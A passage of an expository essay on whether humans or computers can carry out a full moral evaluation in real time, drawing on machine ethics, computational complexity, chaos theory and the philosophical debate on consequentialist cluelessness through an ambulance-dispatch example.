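# Can any agent, human or computer, carry out a full moral evaluation in real time?

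## What would a full moral evaluation in real time require?

To carry out a full moral evaluation, an agent must gather every fact that a moral theory counts as relevant to a choice and then use the theory to compare all the available options. To do this in real time, the agent must finish before the situation's deadline, after which the choice is no longer available or is worth less. People have long suspected that nobody could do this. The suspicion took a more technical form around 2000 in machine ethics, the field that tries to build moral decision making into computers and robots, because people who wanted to program a moral theory had to ask whether any computer could run it. The question applies equally to humans, who are also bounded agents, meaning that their information, memory, computing speed and time are limited.

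Suppose an ambulance dispatcher has one free vehicle, four callers and about a minute to choose. A man of 58, four minutes away, has chest pain. A child eleven minutes away is wheezing, and her father says she is getting worse. An elderly woman who may have a broken hip has been lying on her kitchen floor for two hours, and an hour ago another dispatcher promised her that help was coming. The fourth caller reported a collision on the ring road and hung up before saying whether anyone was hurt. No other vehicle will be free for twenty minutes. Three callers will have to wait wherever the dispatcher sends this one, and the time she spends deciding delays help for all four.

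Gathering facts is only one of the things she has to do in her minute. If a useful question and its answer take fifteen seconds, she can ask four questions but will have no time left to think about the answers. She can't reach the caller who hung up, however fast she works.

She also has to predict or classify to turn the facts into something a moral theory can use. She has to estimate from "chest pain" how likely the man is to die if the crew arrives in four minutes, and how likely if it arrives in twenty-four. She also has to decide whether what her colleague said to the elderly woman was a binding promise or only the sort of reassurance that everyone on a telephone line gives.

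She then has to compare the options. This is quick with four callers and one vehicle, but it would take longer if she had to plan the whole night. She also has to finish by the deadline, which limits all the other work. Asking the child's father another question may improve the decision, but the man's chances fall while the father answers. She does not know exactly when the deadline is, because it depends on how ill people are, which is one of the things she is trying to find out.

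These jobs are worth separating because different things would help with each. A faster computer could speed up the comparison, but it wouldn't get answers from the caller who hung up. A better medical model would improve the predictions, but it would probably need more answers from the callers.

### What the moral theories count

The facts the dispatcher needs depend on the theory she applies. According to consequentialist theories, the rightness of an act depends only on the value of outcomes. In the best-known of these, the utilitarianism of Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, that value depends on the welfare of everyone the act affects. Since nobody knows outcomes for certain, consequentialists commonly work with expected value. They multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, given the act, and add up the results. In symbols, the expected value of an act *a* with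 possible outcomes *o* is EV(*a*) = Σₒ P(*o* given *a*) × V(*o*).

The choice of V can change who gets the vehicle, as some invented figures show. Suppose the vehicle would raise the man's chance of survival from 60 to 85 per cent and the child's from 90 to 97. If every life counts as one, sending it to the man gains 0.25 of a life and sending it to the child gains 0.07, so it goes to him. If years of life count instead, and the man can expect 20 more years and the child 75, the gains are 5 years and 5.25 years, so it goes to her. A full evaluation would also include the other callers, the people who will ring in the next hour while the vehicle is away, and whatever follows from any of these people living or dying, with no obvious place to stop.

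Deontological theories hold that duties or rights, not just outcomes, require some acts and forbid others. On these theories, the promise to the elderly woman matters even if breaking it would do no harm. In a lecture on machine morality, Wallach (2007) included in this family everything from the Ten Commandments to the laws Isaac Asimov wrote for his fictional robots. He also included Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative, which was an attempt to reduce all duties to the principle that one should act only on a rule one could will everyone to follow. Many people give weight to both outcomes and duties. To consider both, a dispatcher needs the survival estimates, the history of the promise, and some way of weighing the chances of survival against the duty to keep the promise.

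A theory of either family supplies a criterion of rightness, which is what makes an act right, whether or not anyone can tell. A decision procedure is the method an agent uses to choose. For example, a dispatch centre may use a card that ranks chest pain above a suspected hip fracture, but nobody thinks the card makes the choice right. An agent that attempts a full moral evaluation uses the criterion itself as its decision procedure, applying it directly and leaving nothing out. Many philosophers deny that a criterion has to be usable in this way. If they are right, a theory could be correct even if no agent could fully apply it, but this doesn't settle how far full evaluation is impossible.

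### How machine ethics came to the question

Colin Allen, a philosopher of science and of mind, came to the subject from outside ethics. In the interview *Morality and Artificial Intelligence*, Allen (2010) recalled that a leading figure in artificial intelligence had listed topics on which philosophers could help, including how to make a machine behave ethically. An AI journal had just invited Allen to write an article. He had worked mostly on animal cognition and had taken postgraduate courses in computer science, so he recruited an ethicist colleague, Gary Varner. *Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent*, which they wrote with Zinser and published in 2000, grew out of the technical question of whether a theory such as Kant's or Bentham's can be computed.

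Allen later called this the top-down approach. A top-down system evaluates its actions according to a complete ethical theory, while a bottom-up system learns or evolves acceptable behaviour from experience and reward. In *Artificial Morality* (2005), Allen, Smit and Wallach compared top-down, bottom-up and hybrid strategies, with the modest aim of getting artificial agents to act as if they were moral agents. They discussed the value and limits of the two approaches again in 2008.

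Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) wrote in *Why Machine Ethics?* that philosophers had typically studied moral agency without worrying about whether anyone could apply their theories mechanically and still reach decisions in a manageable number of steps, so the question had been left to engineers. They proposed that AI and robotics laboratories might test "the computational limits of common ethical theories". In their leading example, a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless the driver steers it onto a branch line, where it will kill one. Driverless trains were already running at airports and on some metro lines, so software could one day have to make this split-second choice.

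Both families of theory are in trouble, even though only consequentialists have to add up outcomes. Wallach's lecture gives the most general explanation in this early work. He noted that deontological systems are notorious for conflicts between their rules and for the difficulty of deciding which rule gives way. He thought the bigger obstacle was one that all the theories share, some version of the frame problem. In artificial intelligence, the frame problem started as a puzzle about how to represent everything that an action leaves unchanged. Ethics faces a wider version, the problem of how an agent can tell which facts are relevant without first examining them all. For example, the colour of the elderly woman's front door may seem irrelevant to the dispatcher, but it matters if the crew has to search an unlit street for her house.

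Wallach added that, under any theory, a machine would need some knowledge of human psychology and of the effects of its own actions. It would also have to judge whether the information it started with was enough, which is hard because it is difficult to estimate how much is missing without looking for it.

Asimov's laws of robotics show that even simply stated duties can be hard to apply. A robot may not injure a human being or let one come to harm, must obey orders unless they conflict with that, and must protect itself unless that conflicts with either. Wallach (2007), in *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots*, concluded from Asimov's stories that a robot would also need a stock of exceptions to the laws, knowledge of what motivates people, and a way to cope when the laws conflict or it cannot predict the effects of its actions. Following the rule against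 letting people come to harm, for example, requires predicting what will harm them. Some duties are still easier to evaluate than consequences, because they concern only a few people and facts, while the consequences of an act have no boundary in space or time. Wallach allowed that some theories are more tractable than others. He also thought that a single theory could serve within a narrow domain, such as cost-benefit reasoning in finance, but that the complexity would grow once a system had to work across several domains and balance several frameworks.

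He was more hopeful about computers than this list of obstacles suggests. He held that people practise a "bounded morality", using rules of thumb and emotional reactions to avoid endless computation. A computer that handles more information could in theory consider more courses of action, in greater depth, and find better answers. But he thought humans were better at framing a problem, recognising patterns and working with incomplete information. He was writing in 2007, and the claim about recognising patterns is now out of date. Still, a computer could be less bounded than a human dispatcher and remain unable to complete the evaluation.

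Allen put it more bluntly, telling his interviewer that there is not enough time in the world to compute all the consequences of an action, "actual or logical", "even if one had perfect information". He concluded that moral agents need dispositions to react acceptably, which they can question a little beforehand and correct in retrospect. Computing consequences is a separate task from gathering facts, and he thought the dispatcher would run out of time even if she had every fact. He skips a step, though. Nobody can list all the logical consequences of a statement, because there are infinitely many, but comparing two options does not always require a list. One can see that 3 to the power of 100 is larger than 2 to the power of 100 without working out either number. Similarly, the dispatcher could compare the man with the child by considering only what the vehicle would change for each, leaving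 out everything that stays the same whichever way she sends it. Whether such shortcuts exist for moral problems in general depends on the problems themselves, and finding out requires a way to measure how much computation they take.

### How to measure the work

Computer scientists measure how much work a computation takes by counting steps, which are elementary operations such as adding or comparing two numbers. They prefer steps to seconds because a new machine may run exactly the same steps in a thousandth of the time an old one takes. They count memory in much the same way. They are most interested in how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem, which they usually write as *n*.

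For the dispatcher's immediate choice, *n* is the number of callers. If she can score each caller independently, she scores each one once and picks the highest. The work grows in proportion to *n*, so ten callers take about ten steps and forty take about forty.

Now suppose she has to decide which callers the vehicle should take on over the whole shift and which to refer to a doctor on call. Scoring each caller separately is no longer enough, since the value of taking one can depend on who else is on the list. For example, one journey can serve two neighbours, and two heart patients may both need the last intensive-care bed. So she has to judge whole sets of callers, and each new caller doubles the number of sets, because the newcomer can be added to or left out of every existing set.

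| Callers | Steps if she scores each caller | Steps if she scores each set of callers | Time for all the sets at a billion a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 16 | far less than a millionth of a second |
| 20 | 20 | 1,048,576 | about a thousandth of a second |
| 40 | 40 | about 1.1 trillion | about 18 minutes |
| 60 | 60 | about 1.15 quintillion | about 36 years |

At that speed the machine can get through the sets for 35 callers in just over half a minute, but with 36 callers it misses the one-minute deadline.

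These figures describe a method that checks every possibility, but a large number of possibilities does not by itself make a problem hard. Ten callers can be ranked by urgency in 3,628,800 different orders, yet a standard sorting method finds the right one with at most 25 comparisons between pairs. It needs so few because the problem has structure. If A is more urgent than B and B is more urgent than C, there is no need to compare A with C. Where a problem has no such structure, so that the value of a set of callers may bear no relation to the value of its parts, no method can safely skip a set, since the skipped set might be the best. Most real problems lie somewhere between these extremes. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies such questions, classifies problems by the best method that could exist for them.

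A problem is tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. For forty callers, *n*³ is 64,000 steps, which a computer can complete almost instantly. The definition is a rough convention. It includes methods that take *n*¹⁰⁰ steps, which would be useless, and excludes methods whose steps double with each added option, even though these work well when *n* is small. It has lasted because the methods people find for tractable problems are mostly usable, and because a number of steps that doubles with each added option eventually exceeds any fixed power of *n*.

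NP-hard problems are defined by comparison with problems whose solutions are quick to check. For example, a dispatcher might need a route that gets a crew to each of twelve callers within that caller's time limit. The dispatcher can check a proposed route in a minute with a pencil, by adding up the travel times and comparing them with the limits. Finding a route that works may take much longer, since there are 479,001,600 orders in which to visit twelve callers. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem with quickly checkable solutions, in the sense that a fast general method for solving it would yield a fast method for solving all of them. Nobody has found such a method in half a century of trying, and nearly all computer scientists believe that none exists, though nobody has proved it.

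Undecidability is a different sort of obstacle. A problem is undecidable if no method gives the right answer in every case, however long it runs, so a faster computer would not help. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop. Undecidable problems could arise in ethics when an agent must determine what an open-ended process will eventually do, or what follows from a rich enough set of rules.

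All three labels describe worst cases. The label NP-hard covers all of a problem's instances as they grow, including the hardest, but many of the instances people meet are easy. If all twelve callers live along one straight road and none is in a hurry, the dispatcher can see a good route at a glance. Undecidable problems have easy instances too, since anyone can tell that a program whose only instruction is to print one word will stop. The labels also apply only to the problem exactly as stated. A dispatcher who will settle for a route that reaches most callers in time is solving a different problem, which may be easier. Complexity results now exist for several moral problems, including planning, and each raises the question of whether the hard instances resemble any choice an agent has to make.

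Such results have one more limit. They start from a problem already written down, with the facts in place, so they apply to comparing options and to some kinds of prediction. They don't include the time needed to gather the facts, such as the fifteen seconds the father needs to describe his daughter's breathing.

### Three readings of "could any agent do it?"

The question in the title has at least three meanings, and an argument that settles it on one may leave it open on another.

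A full moral evaluation is possible in principle if a correct method exists that an agent with unlimited time and memory could carry out. Such an agent could solve NP-hard problems by checking every option, provided that there are finitely many, but no correct method exists for undecidable problems. People who say "in principle" often forget to specify whether the agent is also given the facts. This matters because an agent can't use a method for comparing outcomes if it has no way of learning what the outcomes would be.

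The question can be read as one about realistic resources: whether the work would fit within the time, memory and money that somebody could actually supply, ignoring the dispatcher's one-minute limit. Tractability is the usual proxy for this. Allen's remark about there not being enough time in the world fits this reading. He meant that nobody will ever have enough time, which is a stronger claim than that a dispatcher cannot do it in a minute.

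On one reading, the question is whether a particular agent can evaluate a particular choice before the deadline. The phrase "in real time" makes this the reading that matters most to people who build machines. Its answers can differ from those of complexity theory. A tractable calculation that takes two minutes finishes too late for the man with chest pain, while an exhaustive search that would be infeasible for sixty callers finishes immediately for four.

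Doing the evaluation beforehand can sometimes avoid the problem of a deadline. Allen used the term "operational morality" for machines that work in fairly closed settings with few options, where the designers may be able to foresee the situations and fix the preferred response to each. The dispatcher's card works in much the same way. The people who wrote it had months, and could consult doctors and records that she has no time for. But in a more open environment, Allen added, a machine has to detect the morally relevant features of a situation for itself, and then time limits matter again. The card has a similar limitation, since the people who wrote it didn't know about the promise to the woman on the kitchen floor.

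On the deadline reading, then, the dispatcher fails because she lacks information. One caller has hung up, she has no time to question the others properly, and she most needs to know what condition four strangers will be in twenty minutes from now. The arithmetic of doubling is not the obstacle, since she or any computer can easily compare four options. Even with unlimited computing power, she would not know whether anyone is lying injured on the ring road.

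## Can any agent know enough about the consequences of its acts?

Somebody could drive out to the ring road and look, but most of what a consequentialist counts is harder to find out because it hasn't happened yet. Whether the dispatcher sends her vehicle to the man or to the child, her choice will go on having effects after everyone involved has died, and a full evaluation has to include all those effects.

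In "Ethics in Relation to Conduct", the fifth chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), the philosopher G. E. Moore defined a duty as the act that will cause more good to exist in the universe than any possible alternative. To know that an act is a duty, an agent would need to know every condition that combines with it to produce effects, what those effects are, and every event that the act will influence "throughout an infinite future". The agent would also need to know the value of each effect and how it changes the value of the universe as a whole, which Moore thought could differ from the sum of the values of its parts. The agent would need the same knowledge about every alternative, including those it has not thought of. Moore concluded that nobody ever has reason to suppose that an act is their duty.

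Moore thought it might still be possible to compare just the few options likely to occur to someone. But nobody forecasts more than a few centuries ahead, and most people stop at months or years, so anyone who picks the option with the better foreseeable effects is assuming that later effects will not usually reverse the result. Moore tentatively defended this assumption by arguing that later events depend more and more on circumstances that are the same whatever the agent does, so the effects of any one act may shrink until "it will be all the same a hundred years hence". He admitted that nobody had proved this, and wrote that without a proof there is no rational ground for calling one of two acts even probably right.

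### How small acts change who is born

In his 2000 article *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, the philosopher James Lenman argued that the effects of an act do not diminish over time. Cluelessness here means having no adequate basis for judging which option has better overall consequences.

Lenman's argument starts from acts that change who will later exist. Some do this directly, such as killing a person who would have had children, but many more do it by changing when things happen. Hilary Greaves's *Cluelessness* (2016) gives the example of someone who stops on the way home to help an old lady across the road. This slightly changes the timing of both their journeys, so they advance or delay other people by a few seconds, and those people delay others. Some of the people affected will conceive a child that day, and a delay of seconds almost certainly changes which sperm fertilises the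 egg, and so which child the parents have. An ambulance that makes forty drivers pull over must have this effect much more readily, because it directly delays more people.

An act's effects also spread. Lenman imagined a bandit who raids a village in southern Germany in 100 BC and, on a whim, spares a pregnant woman, Angie, who is an ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Angie need not be unusual. Shiller, in *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects*, pointed out that Hitler's family tree has about 2¹⁰⁰ places in her generation. That is vastly more than the number of people then alive, so the same people must each fill many places. Most people of her time who had any descendants in the twentieth century would therefore be among Hitler's ancestors.

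Counting forwards gives a similar result. Shiller estimated that the number of changed people at least doubles, on average, with each generation. Starting from one changed birth, 33 doublings give about 8.6 billion people, more than are alive today, and 33 generations take less than a thousand years. Families intermarry, which slows the later doublings, but changed people also alter the timing of events in the lives of people they are not related to.

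The last step is to compare the consequences an agent can foresee with all the actual ones. The foreseeable consequences are only "a drop in the ocean", according to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* (2009). If the rightness of an act depends on its actual consequences, it is almost impossible to tell whether most important acts are right. This would apply even to Hitler's decision to begin the Holocaust, and Lenman took this absurd result as a reason to reject consequentialism. In *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, Dorsey (2012) answered that such ignorance should trouble consequentialists no more than general scepticism troubles people who believe in a mind-independent world. But one can reject Lenman's conclusion about consequentialism and still accept that agents are this ignorant of the consequences of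 their acts.

The argument has a gap between its second and third steps, because a world with different people in it is not necessarily better or worse. If a town's entire population were replaced by other people who behaved in much the same way, the total amount of good might hardly change. Shiller noted that Lenman needs the further premise that large differences in who exists lead to large differences in what matters. The MIT notes include a similar reply, that Hitler's birth may not have been necessary for the Holocaust. Nobody can rerun history to check this, but people have rerun the weather in computer simulations.

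### What weather forecasting suggests

Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, discovered by accident in 1961 how fast small differences can grow. To repeat part of a run of a simplified weather model, he typed in 0.506 from the printout, but the computer had used 0.506127 in the original run. The new run followed the old one for a while, but the gap between them doubled about every four simulated days, and during the second month all resemblance disappeared. In 1963 he published a system of only three equations that behaves the same way, even though it contains no randomness.

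This is sensitivity to initial conditions. If an error starts at size *e* and doubles every *T* days, then after *t* days it has grown to *e* × 2^(*t*/*T*), until it is as large as the difference between two randomly chosen days and the forecast is worthless. Suppose that errors double every two days and a weather service learns to measure a thousand times more precisely. The new error takes about ten doublings, a factor of 1,024, to reach the old error's starting size, so the service can forecast about twenty days further ahead. To gain a year, it would need about 182 doublings, so its measurements would have to be more precise by a factor of roughly 1 followed by 55 zeros. Air temperature isn't defined that precisely, because it is an average over the motion of molecules.

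Two days is a reasonable round figure for the doubling time. In 1969, Lorenz compared pairs of days with similar weather maps and estimated that very small errors would double in about two and a half days. Other estimates for large weather systems range from about five days, in the 1960s, to about a day and a half in the forecasting models of the 1990s. At those rates, the thousandfold improvement would add between 15 and 50 days to the forecast.

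The formula overstates how far ahead the real atmosphere can be forecast, because errors in small features such as single thunderstorms double within hours. Lorenz argued, also in 1969, that each refinement would therefore add less time than the one before. If the first added four days, the second two, the third one and so on, the total would never reach eight days. Meteorologists usually put the limit for forecasting a particular day's weather at about two weeks, which would make most of the twenty days in the example unattainable.

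The limit matters for Lenman's argument because weather affects who stays in, who misses a train and who meets whom. An agent who can't predict rain three months ahead can't predict which children people will conceive then either. But the limit applies to the weather on particular days, not to long-run averages. Everyone knows that Munich will be warmer next July than in January, even though nobody can say whether it will rain there on 9 July. Perhaps the amount of good in the far future is like such an average, and the dispatcher's choice changes particular events without changing that amount.

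Shiller defended a version of this. He supposed that some events are truly random, so an act leaves a huge number of futures open. He measured an act's effect by how far it shifts their probabilities, taking half the sum of the absolute differences. For example, changing a coin's chance of landing heads from 50 to 60 per cent is a shift of 0.1. Placing the three of diamonds on top of a pack doesn't change the probability of drawing it next if someone shuffles the pack thoroughly first, and Shiller thought that the generations between Angie and Hitler had a similar effect. Sparing her made Hitler possible, but may not have changed the probability of someone just like him. More generally, large random samples from one population resemble each other, so the futures left open by sparing Angie and by killing her should contain about the same proportion of genocides.

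Moore's hope seems more plausible on this account than on the biology alone. This depends on chance being real and common, which Shiller acknowledged is uncertain. If there is no chance, each act has only one future, so there is no sample to average over. It also depends on the act leaving open something like a random selection of futures. That is plausible for stopping to help a pedestrian, but much less so for founding a religion or vaccinating a continent, which push many later events in the same direction.

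### Do the unknown effects cancel out?

A common reply to Lenman is that an act's unforeseeable good and bad effects will roughly cancel, so an agent can ignore them. Greaves separates this reply into two claims and finds one false and the other partly true.

The false one is about actual effects. Suppose, as she did, that an act has many unforeseen effects, that each is equally likely to add or subtract one unit of good, and that they are independent. Their running total is a random walk, like the position of someone who tosses a coin before each step to decide whether to go left or right. After *n* steps, the average distance from the start is about √(2*n*/π), or 0.8 times the square root of *n*.

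| Unforeseen effects | Typical net result, in either direction | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 8 | 8 per cent |
| 10,000 | about 80 | 0.8 per cent |
| 1,000,000 | about 800 | 0.08 per cent |

The net result grows as the number of unforeseen effects rises, and the agent has to weigh it against the effects she can foresee. It shrinks only as a proportion of everything that happens, as the last column shows, which may explain why cancellation sounds right. On the invented figures for the dispatcher, sending the vehicle to the man saves 0.18 of a life more than sending it to the child. If the choice also has a million unforeseen effects worth one life each, she has to weigh that 0.18 against a net result of about 800 lives in an unknown direction. Her chance of having picked the option that turns out better is then less than 0.1 percentage points above 50 per cent. Greaves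 accepted this much of Lenman's case, and concluded that nobody is justified in being much more than 50 per cent confident that one act will have better actual consequences than another.

The other claim is about expected value. For every story in which sending the ambulance to the man leads through a chain of delays to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, there is a matching story in which sending it to the child does. If the dispatcher has no more reason to believe one than the other, she should give them the same probability. The difference in expected value between two acts *a* and *b* is then

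EV(*a*) − EV(*b*) = foreseeable difference + Σ [P(*e* given *a*) − P(*e* given *b*)] × V(*e*),

where the sum runs over every unforeseeable effect *e*. Each square bracket is zero, so the whole sum is zero, and 0.18 of a life is still the difference between the options.

This is a good answer to the idea that large hidden stakes make small visible ones irrelevant. The MIT notes give the example of a human life, which does not become less valuable because other lives are also at stake. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum that borrows Lenman's title, *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, likewise holds that "invisible high stakes" do not change ordinary verdicts about expected value.

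The answer assumes, however, that an agent with no evidence either way should treat two possibilities as equally probable. Philosophers call this the principle of indifference, and Lenman rejected it. Without restrictions, the principle contradicts itself. If someone is about to take a book from a shelf, and you know only that each cover has a single colour, the principle gives a probability of one half that the book is red, because it is either red or not red. But if you divide the possibilities into ten colours, the principle gives a probability of one in ten. Greaves replied that a principle can fail in general and still hold in a restricted range of cases. Nobody doubts that you should give heads a probability of one half if you know only that a coin has two sides, and doctors rely on similar assumptions when they interpret medical trials. She conceded that nobody knows how to state the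 right restriction.

One way to test a case for symmetry is to swap the names of the two acts and see whether the evidence changes. If the crew can reach the man by either of two similar streets, swapping the streets changes nothing that the dispatcher knows about the twenty-second century. Swapping the man and the child does change the evidence, because the child may grow up to have children, while the man will probably have no more. Saving her is likely to make the future population slightly larger, which affects housing, emissions and the number of future doctors. Saving the man is not equally likely to have these effects, so the dispatcher can't assume that they cancel out.

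The cancellation also has to be almost exact. Suppose that sending the vehicle to the child raises the probability of some catastrophe by one in a trillion, and that ten trillion future lives would be lost in it. The expected loss is ten lives, more than fifty times the 0.18 she was trying to protect. This problem does not arise when the evidence is symmetrical, because the probabilities are then exactly equal. But if the evidence is only nearly symmetrical, calling the remaining difference negligible assumes what needs to be shown.

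### When the evidence points both ways

Greaves called the symmetrical cases simple cluelessness and thought them harmless. She contrasted them with complex cluelessness, in which an agent has some reason to think that the unforeseeable effects of one act would tend to be much better, some reason to think the same of the other act, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other. The principle of indifference doesn't help here, because having inconclusive arguments on both sides is different from having no evidence, and it isn't sensible to assign a probability of one half whenever a debate is unresolved.

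Greaves took her main example from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as possible with the money and time they give. Charity evaluators rank the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes insecticide-treated bednets, very highly. Greaves noted that the standard calculation counted only the deaths the nets prevent among children under five. But saving children also changes the size of the population, because the survivors have families and parents who expect their children to live may have fewer children. People disagree about whether the world has too many people or too few. Free nets from abroad may also weaken the pressure on governments to provide health care themselves. Any of these effects might outweigh the lives the evaluators count.

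Yim (2019), in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, rejected Greaves's distinction and concluded that cluelessness is a worse problem than Greaves believed. The dispatcher's case gives this some support. It looked simple until someone mentioned the callers' ages, and most choices between two people would probably also stop looking simple once such details were known. In some choices, such as the one between the two streets, nobody can name even a weak reason that favours one side in the long run, but people don't find those choices morally difficult.

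Andreas Mogensen, a philosopher then at the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford, used complex cases in *Maximal cluelessness* (2019) to argue that a donor who cares only about doing the most good need not prefer the Against Malaria Foundation to the Make-A-Wish Foundation. Make-A-Wish arranges treats for seriously ill children in the United States, and an average wish cost about $7,500. Mogensen reached this conclusion even though a bednet cost about $4.50 and the evaluator GiveWell had estimated in 2018 that the nets saved the life of a child under five for every $4,500 or so.

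His argument depends on how an agent should represent deep uncertainty. If the evidence is too thin or too mixed to support a single probability, such as 0.3, he thought it reasonable to hold a set of probability assignments and calculate each act's expected value on every one. He applied the maximality rule, which permits an act unless some other act has a higher expected value on every assignment in the set. Suppose that a donation that pays for wishes is worth 1 on every assignment, while a donation that pays for nets is worth 50 on the assignments that are optimistic about population growth and minus 20 on the pessimistic ones. The rule permits both donations because neither is better on every assignment. This does not make them equally good, since adding a small bonus to one would not settle the choice.

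The conclusion then depends on whether the set includes pessimistic assignments. Mogensen thought it did because so much might be at stake. He cited a calculation by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which cutting the risk of human extinction by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point has an expected value a hundred billion times that of a billion human lives. A change in population or in the pace of invention could easily alter the risk by that much, in either direction. The calculation also limits Shiller's argument, because a shift of that size, 10⁻²⁰, is the example he gave of an effect too small to call massive. If the future is as large as Bostrom supposed, an act's effects on the probabilities can dissipate almost completely and still dominate the calculation.

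Mogensen expected the same result for other health charities. He doubted that work aimed directly at preventing extinction would be an exception, because nobody has good evidence that such work succeeds. He acknowledged that he could not prove that a rational agent's probabilities must be so spread out, and that he relied largely on intuition for this step. He was inclined to believe that the usual charity rankings are correct, but he had no decision theory that supported them without understating the uncertainty.

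The maximality rule has a known fault, which Mogensen took from the philosopher Adam Elga. Suppose you think the probability of rain tomorrow is between 0.3 and 0.7. One bet pays $15 if it stays dry and loses $10 if it rains. A second bet, offered just afterwards, pays $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it stays dry. Anyone who accepts both is certain to gain $5. If the probability of rain is *x*, the first bet is worth 15 − 25*x* dollars, which is negative when *x* is above 0.6, and the second is worth 25*x* − 10, which is negative when *x* is below 0.4. Your range includes probabilities above 0.6 and below 0.4, so the rule lets you refuse each bet in turn and miss a certain gain of $5. Mogensen answered that the rival rules have faults at least as bad. Under one of them, agents judge every act by its worst expected value across the set of probabilities, which is more pessimistic than rationality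 can require.

A more traditional reply does without the sets. On the orthodox view, a rational agent settles on one probability for each possibility, however she gets there, and then maximises expected value, so she always has an answer. But two sensible people with the same evidence may settle on different probabilities and get opposite answers, and neither can show that the other made a mistake. Greaves took the orthodox view seriously and noted in its favour that choosing a job, having children and giving up caffeine all have the structure of complex cluelessness, yet hardly anyone finds these decisions paralysing. She thought that either donors troubled by bednets are worrying too much, or their trouble comes from something other than the structure she described.

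Joanna Burch-Brown argued in 2014, on statistical grounds, that Lenman was too pessimistic. Individual acts may have huge and unpredictable consequences, but in Shiller's summary of her view "we can know something about the typical consequences of types of actions". The random walk shows how this could work. If a type of act has an average advantage of 0.18 lives and each act adds unforeseen effects that typically come to about 1,000 lives either way, the advantage can't be detected in a single case. Over *n* acts, the advantage adds up to 0.18 × *n* while the random part grows only as 1,000 × √*n*, so the advantage is larger after about 31 million acts. On these figures, a health service that sends ambulances to the sickest callers for long enough would very probably do more good than one that sends them at random.

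This is the most useful of the replies, because it makes even actual consequences partly predictable and suits agents who follow general policies. The same arithmetic limits it, because even a slight bias in the unforeseen effects of a type of act also grows in proportion to *n* as the act is repeated. Bednets might have such a bias. Observed patterns can reveal it over years or decades, but no one has tracked a large sample of acts for a thousand years.

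Not everyone thinks Mogensen went too far. In *Brief notes on key limitations in Mogensen's Maximal cluelessness*, which he called a rather shallow post, Buhler (2025) complained that Mogensen understated the uncertainty by leaving out things about which we are especially clueless.

### What better data could reveal

Research could reduce some of this ignorance. The studies that Mogensen cited disagree about whether births fall by as much as child deaths do, partly because they use different methods. Researchers could learn more by comparing districts that received nets early with similar districts that received them late. Government budgets would show whether health spending falls when foreign donors arrive. A dispatch centre could match its calls to hospital records to find out how often "chest pain" means a heart attack. Findings like these would shrink the set of reasonable probabilities,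 and some choices that look like cases of complex cluelessness today would become clear, at least for the next few decades.

Even complete knowledge of the consequences would not settle whether a larger population is good. That depends partly on facts about food, climate and invention, and partly on whether adding people whose lives are worth living makes the world better. An agent could know every fact about the next century and still be unable to rank two versions of it, because the agent had not decided what to value.

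The identities of distant descendants are unknowable to an agent for a different reason. If nothing happens by chance, a being outside the world who knew its exact state and its laws could in principle work out both of the dispatcher's futures. An agent inside the world has to measure that state with instruments that are part of the world and disturb it, and even a tiny error would grow. When the dispatcher acts on her forecast, she also changes what she was forecasting. If some events do happen by chance, she can't find out how they will turn out because their outcomes aren't yet settled.

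Waiting does not help either, because only one of the options ever happens. Medical trials can estimate a treatment's average effect by giving it to one group of patients and not another, but no one can observe the same emergency with the ambulance sent to the child instead. Even a thousand years later, someone with a complete record of everything that followed from sending it to the man could not tell from that record alone whether the dispatcher chose the better option. They would also have to calculate what would have happened if it had gone to the child, starting from the exact position of every car on the road that night.

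## How much computing does it take to find the best option?

Suppose the dispatcher could type any action into a machine and instantly get a number for how good all its consequences would be, including those for the most distant descendants. In *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, Stenseke (2023) gives consequentialist agents a perfect predictor of this kind, which computer scientists call an oracle, to see how much work is left. Gips, in *Towards the Ethical Robot*, listed four things a consequentialist robot could use: a description of the situation, a way of generating possible actions, a way of predicting the result of each, and a way of evaluating results. Stenseke's agent starts with a complete list of actions, and the predictor forecasts and evaluates their results in a single step, so the agent only has to find the action with the highest number.

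### Choosing with a perfect predictor

Finding the best option is easy if the agent will do only one thing. The work grows in proportion to the number of options, as it does when scoring callers one at a time. Stenseke counted the steps in a simple program that checks each option in turn and remembers the best so far, and got 5*n* + 3 steps for *n* options, or 53 for ten. The agent has to check all *n*, because any option it skips might be the best.

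Caring about several values adds little work. If the machine reports pleasure, fairness and trust separately, she asks three questions about each option and adds up the answers, so ten options take thirty questions. Someone has to decide how much fairness is worth a given amount of pleasure, but that is a moral problem and takes no computing. Her attitude to risk may change which option she chooses, but the number of steps stays about the same. One of Stenseke's examples is an act with a 20 per cent chance of an outcome worth −2 and an 80 per cent chance of one worth 4. An agent who maximises expected value scores it at 2.8, while one who looks only at the worst outcome scores it at −2.

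Finding the best option becomes hard when the agent can combine acts, as with the dispatcher's sets of callers. Stenseke gives the example of a salad bar where sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple each taste good but are terrible together, so picking the best ingredients one by one does not produce the best salad. Thirty ingredients make 1,073,741,823 possible salads, which would take 34 years to imagine at one per second. Sixty ingredients would take about 37 years at a billion salads per second, though Stenseke mistakenly gives 37 billion years.

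A limit on the number of acts keeps the problem small. If the dispatcher has ten calls and her one ambulance can serve at most two of them, she has 55 sets of calls to consider. If it can serve any number, she has 1,023.

So far this ignores the order of the calls, which affects the consequences too. If the ambulance goes to the man with chest pain and then to the wheezing child, she waits longer, and if it goes to her first, he does. Each set of calls therefore stands for many plans. The number of plans that serve exactly *k* calls out of *n*, in some order, is *n*!/(*n* − *k*)!, where *n*! means *n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 1. Adding this up for every *k* from 1 to *n* gives

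*n*! × (1 + 1/1! + 1/2! + … + 1/(*n* − 1)!).

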